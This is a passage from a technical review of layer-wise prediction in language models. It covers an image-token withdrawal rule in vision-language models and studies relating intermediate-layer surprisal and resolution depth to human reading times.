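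Wu and colleagues also trained the model to tell real clips from a single repeated frame, so it would attend to movement. This training raised accuracy to 74.0% with 70% of the patches kept. On ActivityNet, where videos last almost two minutes on average, their best model scored 75.4 on a measure of ranking quality with 32.5 billion operations. An older system that picks out a few useful frames scored 77.2 with 25.8 billion. For long videos, choosing frames may matter more than choosing patches within each frame.

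### Withdrawing the image from a language model

A vision-language model usually turns the image into tokens and places them before the user's question. Every layer of the language model then processes the image tokens along with the text. Varest, from October 2026, includes an optional rule that removes all of the image tokens once the answer looks settled. It reads the last position of the prompt with the logit lens and withdraws the image after the first layer $\ell$ that meets three conditions:

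$$\ell \ge 8, \qquad t_{\ell-2} = t_{\ell-1} = t_\ell, \qquad H(p_\ell) \le 1 \text{ nat}.$$

Before the model drops the image, the top token must stay the same for three layers, as in the patience rule, and the entropy must be low. The text still goes through every layer, so this isn't an early exit, and later layers can change the answer. The entropy condition is quite lenient. A prediction split evenly between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so the model could lose access to the image before it clearly favors either answer.

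Fu and colleagues added this rule to models that already used Varest's merging and pruning. Score changes are in points out of 100, averaged over 15 measures.

| Model | Image withdrawn | Image-token processing saved | Score change | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.0% of inputs | 9.6% | −0.10 | 80.8 → 89.4 ms |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.6% | 12.9% | −0.21 | 124.2 → 134.2 ms |
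| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 86.9% | 8.6% | −0.21 | 94.5 → 113.6 ms |

The savings are small because few image tokens are left by the time the rule applies. At the smallest budget, the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B processes 51 image tokens in each of its first 16 layers and 13 in each of the rest, for a total of 1,024 token-layers. Dropping the remaining image tokens after layer 20 saves $13 \times 12 = 156$ token-layers, about 15% of the total.

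All three models became slower, because checking the prediction after each layer took more time than processing fewer tokens saved. These times are for one question at a time. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger batches might benefit, but they don't report testing this.

How long a model needs the image depends strongly on the task. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all the image tokens after a fixed layer and looked for the earliest layer at which performance fell by no more than 1%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, this was layer 10 for questions about diagrams and the last layer for charts. The median was layer 18. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, some tasks that involve locating an object also needed the image in every layer.

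The adaptive rule allows for some of this variation, but it still does worst on tests that require reading text. It lowered LLaVA-NeXT-8B's scores by 1.43 points on documents and 0.99 on text in photographs, but by less than 0.1 on most other tests. One likely reason is that the rule checks only the first token of the answer. If the answer is a long invoice number, the model's prediction of the first digit may stop changing well before the model has read the rest. When it generates the later digits, the model can still use the image tokens in the key-value cache for the layers that ran before those tokens were removed, but it has none in the layers above.

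## Do people read more slowly the words that a model settles late?

People spend longer on words they don't expect. Surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, turns this observation into a formula. If a reader expects word $w$ after context $c$ with probability $p_H(w \mid c)$, the time spent on the word is

$$\text{time} = a - b \log p_H(w \mid c).$$

A word's surprisal is its negative log probability, and each halving of the probability adds the same amount of reading time. If each bit of surprisal added 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), a word with a probability of 1/2 would take 20 milliseconds longer to read than a word with a probability of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/64 would take 120 milliseconds longer.

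Nobody can observe a reader's probabilities directly, so researchers usually substitute those of a language model, as Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues explain in *Probing for Reading Times* (2026). Researchers normally take these probabilities from the model's last layer.

In Levy's version of the theory, everything else about a sentence affects reading effort only through the word's probability. Two equally surprising words should therefore take equally long to read, after allowing for factors such as word length. If people take longer on the one that a model settles late, either the model's probabilities differ from the reader's or the theory leaves something out.

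### Better models, worse predictions

Small models that predicted text better generally predicted reading times better too, but among modern models, the larger ones in a family tend to fit reading times worse. One suggested reason is that large models predict rare words too well. A model trained on a great deal of text may easily predict a name or technical term that slows most people down.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) looked for a better match in the models' internal layers. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens to compute each word's surprisal at every layer of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with up to 66 billion parameters. For each layer, they fitted one regression with the current word's surprisal and one without it. Both regressions included the length and frequency of the current word and the two words before it,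 because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next.

The table shows how much surprisal improved the fit, measured as the gain in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000. Each figure is an average over models and over a fifth of the layers, read with the tuned lens. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each word. In the Maze task, they choose the next word from two candidates. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

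| Text | Measure | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 16.88 | 11.36 | 6.32 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 9.70 | 24.15 | 39.63 |
| UCL sentences | First-pass gaze | 16.28 | 11.87 | 5.57 |
| UCL sentences | N400 | 11.31 | 16.19 | 37.11 |
| Filler sentences | First-pass gaze | 8.94 | 12.91 | 14.00 |
| Filler sentences | Maze | 9.96 | 52.00 | 88.64 |

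For the first two texts, early layers best predict how long people look at a word or wait before pressing the button, and late layers best predict the slower measures. For the filler sentences, however, late layers are better at predicting even gaze durations. In another test on 13 languages, a layer before the last was best in 55 of 66 cases, but the best layers tended to come later than in the English data.

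When each model was scored at its best layer, larger models predicted the human data at least as well as smaller ones, except on the Maze data for Natural Stories. This comparison somewhat favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from and the same data were used to choose the layer and score it. But this advantage can't explain the whole result. On the reading data, with the logit lens, typically about 80% of a large model's internal layers did better than the last layer of any model in its family.

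Kuribayashi and colleagues also suggest that early layers may predict fast reading well because they use less context, which is a simpler explanation than a resemblance between early layers and the first moments of reading. Surprisal from early layers closely resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. People with limited working memory may likewise rely mostly on nearby words when they read quickly, whereas the Maze task forces them to use more of the sentence. The regressions didn't include bigram surprisal, so early layers may have predicted reading well partly because they supplied that information.

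### Sentences that mislead the reader

In "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over", a reader first takes the soup to be what the cook stirred, and has to reconsider at "boiled". Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence. According to summaries in later papers, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues found in 2026 that later layers predict reading difficulty better for these sentences, the reverse of the usual pattern. Adding measures of how much the prediction changed between the first and last layers also improved the fit over surprisal alone.

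Surprisal from ordinary models greatly underestimates how much people slow down at such points. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) proposes that the effort depends on how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure:

$$\text{effort} = D\big(p(Y \mid w_1 \dots w_i)\,\|\,q(Y \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\big),$$

where $Y$ is the syntactic structure, without the words, and $D$ is a divergence such as KL. On this proposal, two equally improbable words can require different amounts of effort, because one confirms the expected structure and the other overturns it.

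Surprisal may still be enough if the probabilities come from a different model. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned language models on garden-path sentences so that their surprisal matched human reading times. The models captured the slowdown on garden-path sentences they hadn't seen, and their predictions for ordinary text also improved. This shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not that readers have them, because training on reading times could teach a model to represent any kind of effort as a low probability.

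### Chicago before Springfield

Layers can also help predict how people answer questions. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares 18 language models and two vision transformers with people on tasks such as naming capitals, classifying animals and judging arguments. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, people asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before they remember Springfield.

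At each layer, the researchers computed the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, so it resembles a settling layer for a choice between two options. A second measure, "change of mind", is how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before recovering. If the difference goes from −1 to −3 and then to +2, the change of mind is 3. If the difference ends at −2 instead, it is 1.

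The time to decision was generally longer when a tempting wrong answer existed. Adding measures of this kind to the output of either the last layer or a middle layer often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. But many of the individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models weren't always better. The tasks didn't involve reading times, and choosing between Chicago and Springfield takes much longer than reading a word.

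### Different readers and whole vectors

If early layers fit fast reading because they use little context, readers who depend more on context should match later layers. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested this on people reading English as a second language. They compared the quarter of readers who scored highest on a vocabulary test with the quarter who scored lowest. For each group, they calculated the average layer, weighted by how much each layer's surprisal improved the regression:

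$$PD = \frac{\sum_k k\,\Delta LL_k}{N \sum_k \Delta LL_k}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $\Delta LL_k$ is the improvement from layer $k$. For first-pass gaze, the average was later for readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of 12 models, but the mean difference was only 0.024, or about one layer in a 40-layer model. Without two Gemma models, the difference falls to about 0.01. For total gaze duration, which includes later looks at the same word, the groups hardly differed. Total gaze duration matched later layers than first-pass gaze did in all 12 models for readers with larger vocabularies and in 10 for readers with smaller ones.

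Tsipidi and colleagues predicted reading times from the whole residual-stream vector at each layer, without converting it into word probabilities. In English, vectors from early layers predicted the durations of the first look at a word and the first-pass gaze better than surprisal did, but surprisal was often as good or better for total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number predictors were often at least as good as the vectors.

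These vectors come from the word's own position, after the model has processed it, so they can encode the word's spelling or meaning as well as how predictable it was. A vector of 2,048 numbers also gives a regression far more freedom to fit the data than one surprisal value does. Lin and colleagues found in other work that vectors from untrained networks, which have not learned to predict language, reproduce much of the fit.

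### Where a word's surprisal changes

Apart from the response-time experiments, these studies mostly choose a layer for a whole dataset or compare two layers. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, instead measure for each word how far through the network its surprisal changes. If $s_i$ is the word's surprisal after layer $i$ and $s_0$ its surprisal before any layer has run, the resolution depth is

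$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}.$$

This is the average depth of the changes, weighted by their size. Suppose two words in a four-layer model both start at 10 nats and end at 4:

| Word | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.17 |
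| Late | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 |

For the late word, the changes are 0, 1, 1 and 4, at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The depth-weighted sum is 4.5, and dividing it by the total change of 6 gives 0.75. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both words.

Unlike a settling layer, resolution depth has no threshold and follows the word that actually appears in the text, even if that word is never the model's top choice. Riccio and Maturo first tried using a threshold. They measured the depth by which 90% of the change had happened, but this depth fell in the last fifth of the network for 60% to 89% of the words.

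The reading data came from eight English collections with 81,957 usable words, including a complete Agatha Christie novel, Guardian articles and edited stories. Six collections came from eye tracking and two from self-paced reading. The main eye-tracking measure was go-past time, which runs from the first look at a word until the eyes move beyond it, including any looks back. The ten models were versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Predictions from their intermediate layers were obtained with the released tuned lenses, which may be undertrained.

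The regression already contained each word's length, frequency, position and bigram surprisal, the final surprisal and entropy, and the total amount of change across the layers. It also contained surprisal from whichever earlier layer worked best on the training data. Riccio and Maturo added the resolution depths of the current word and the one before it, and measured how much better the regression predicted reading times in texts not used to fit it.

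### A small gain, mostly from two collections

Words that resolved later took longer to read, and so did the words after them. Averaged over all words and models, resolution depth improved the prediction of reading time by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a nat of log-likelihood) per word, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40 and $p = 0.001$. This gain is about 2% of the 12.05 millinats that final-layer surprisal adds to a simpler regression. For GPT-2 on the Guardian articles, where the effect was among the strongest, an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth lengthened go-past time by 0.6% to 1.3%, or about 2 milliseconds for a word that takes 250 milliseconds to read. Go-past time on the next word increased slightly more.

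| Collection | Usable words | Gain (millinats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| GECO (novel) | 33,624 | 0.08 |
| OneStop (Guardian articles) | 25,359 | 0.51 |
| Natural Stories | 9,237 | 0.55 |
| ZuCo (Wikipedia sentences) | 4,711 | 0.30 |
| UCL, self-paced | 3,874 | 0.36 |
| Provo (short passages) | 2,115 | −0.12 |
| MECO (encyclopedic texts) | 1,732 | −0.20 |
| UCL, eye tracking | 1,305 | −1.30 |

OneStop and Natural Stories contain 42% of the words but provide about 85% of the total gain. GPT-2's gain nearly disappears without OneStop, and Pythia's is no longer significant without Natural Stories. OPT still shows a gain when either one is left out.

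The average over words describes only these texts. To estimate the gain in other collections, Riccio and Maturo also used a random-effects model, which treats the eight collections as a sample from many possible ones. This gave a mean gain of only 0.07 ($p = 0.37$), with a predicted range for a new collection from −0.93 to 1.07. A repeat of the study on one new collection could easily find no gain.

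A regression with two extra coefficients fits some noise in the training texts and predicts new texts slightly worse, so the negative values don't mean that readers speed up on words that the model settles late. With $n$ independent words, two useless coefficients worsen predictions by about $1/n$ nats per word, which is already 0.77 millinats for the smallest collection.

To separate this penalty from any real effect, the researchers shuffled the order of all layers but the last and recalculated the resolution depth. The average gain fell to −0.02, and untrained networks gave −0.03. The true order gave a larger gain than the shuffled one in seven of the eight collections, with a random-effects mean of 0.23 ($p = 0.016$). So resolution depth seems to contain some information about reading, though often too little to improve predictions.

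Part of this information comes from the size of the change in the previous word's surprisal. Controlling for that reduced the gain from 0.26 to 0.12 ($p = 0.029$). The gain also depends on the readout. It was 0.01 ($p = 0.39$) when the researchers used the logit lens throughout and left out the reading taken before the first layer. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### The usual settling layer predicts nothing

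Riccio and Maturo also tested prediction depth, the layer from which the top token no longer changes. Adding it instead of resolution depth gave a gain of −0.004 ($p = 0.52$). Two other measures did no better: the depth at which the gap between surprisal and its final value fell to 10% of surprisal's range, and the depth of the largest single drop. The study therefore finds no sign that people read late-settling words more slowly when settling is defined by prediction depth, as it is for early exits.

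This is probably because the measures can follow different words. If a text says "doctor" where the model expected "nurse", prediction depth records the layer at which "nurse" became the model's top prediction, but the reader sees "doctor". Resolution depth follows "doctor" even if it never ranked above tenth. Recording a single layer also leaves out most of the information about how the prediction changed.

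### Function words that resolve late

Among words of similar final surprisal, Riccio and Maturo found that those that resolved late tended to be shorter and more frequent than those that resolved early. Typically, 55% of the late words were function words, compared with 50% of the early ones. With the largest GPT-2 on the Guardian articles, common late words included "and", "in", "a" and "to", while common early ones included "have", "is" and "was". "The" was common in both groups.

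This could still be consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that function words settle early, because they count a "the" only where the model itself chose it, mostly in places where "the" is easy to predict. Riccio and Maturo include every "the" in the text and compare it with other words that are equally surprising, which removes the advantage that function words usually have from being predictable. Words with low surprisal tend to have a lower resolution depth, so function words could still resolve early as a class.

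The way resolution depth is calculated may also contribute. Common words start with low surprisal because early layers favour them. Suppose the surprisal of "river" is 12, 6, 5, 4 and 3 nats at successive layers, and that of "and" is 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3. Both fall by one nat at each of the last two layers, but their resolution depths are 0.29 and 0.75, because the large early drop for "river" outweighs its later changes.

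Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word resolves late when the nearby words don't determine it but the wider context does. Words like "and" and "in" often begin a new phrase, and whether a phrase can begin there may depend on the whole sentence. Controlling for the difference between function words and other words left the gain at 0.26, so that difference doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

### Expectations or effort?

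Riccio and Maturo give two possible explanations. Readers' expectations may not match the predictions of any single layer, so resolution depth helps correct the model's estimate. Alternatively, some words may require more computation to predict, in people as well as in models, and that computation may take time even when the final probability is the same.

If resolution depth only corrects the estimate, it should add nothing once researchers know how strongly people expect each word. Blending several layers should also help. Averaging a word's surprisal over all the layers improved predictions by 0.14 on its own, and resolution depth then added only 0.10 ($p = 0.067$). This average corresponds to a geometric mean of the layers' probabilities, so a single blended probability can replace much of the information about when the model settles on a word.

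The differences between models also fit this explanation. Pythia's resolution depth helps predict reading times on Natural Stories, while GPT-2's has almost no relationship with them. Models' predictions can differ from readers' expectations in different ways, so the correction would differ too. If the extra reading time came from the difficulty of the word itself, we would expect the models' resolution depths to agree more about which words are slow.

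Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared model probabilities with human guesses about the last word of 3,085 sentences. In all three models they tested, the last layer matched the guesses best, with a correlation of up to 0.45. So intermediate layers don't seem to be closer to what people expect when they have time to think, though they could still be closer to what people expect when reading quickly. The models were also small, and the last layers of small models already predict reading times fairly well.

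If computation takes readers time, they should read late-resolved words more slowly than early-resolved ones, even when they expect both equally strongly. Prediction depth doesn't predict reading times, which is a problem for the simplest form of this idea, in which readers stop computing once their best guess no longer changes. Neither late settling nor a high resolution depth shows that a word needed more computation.

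The explanation based on expectations seems more likely for now, but the decisive test would compare words that people guess equally often but that resolve at different depths. The Provo passages come with human guesses that allow this comparison, although resolution depth didn't improve predictions there. Collecting guesses for the Guardian articles, where GPT-2's effect is strongest, would be more informative. Each word would need many participants, because a word that nobody guesses could have a probability of one in a hundred or one in a million.
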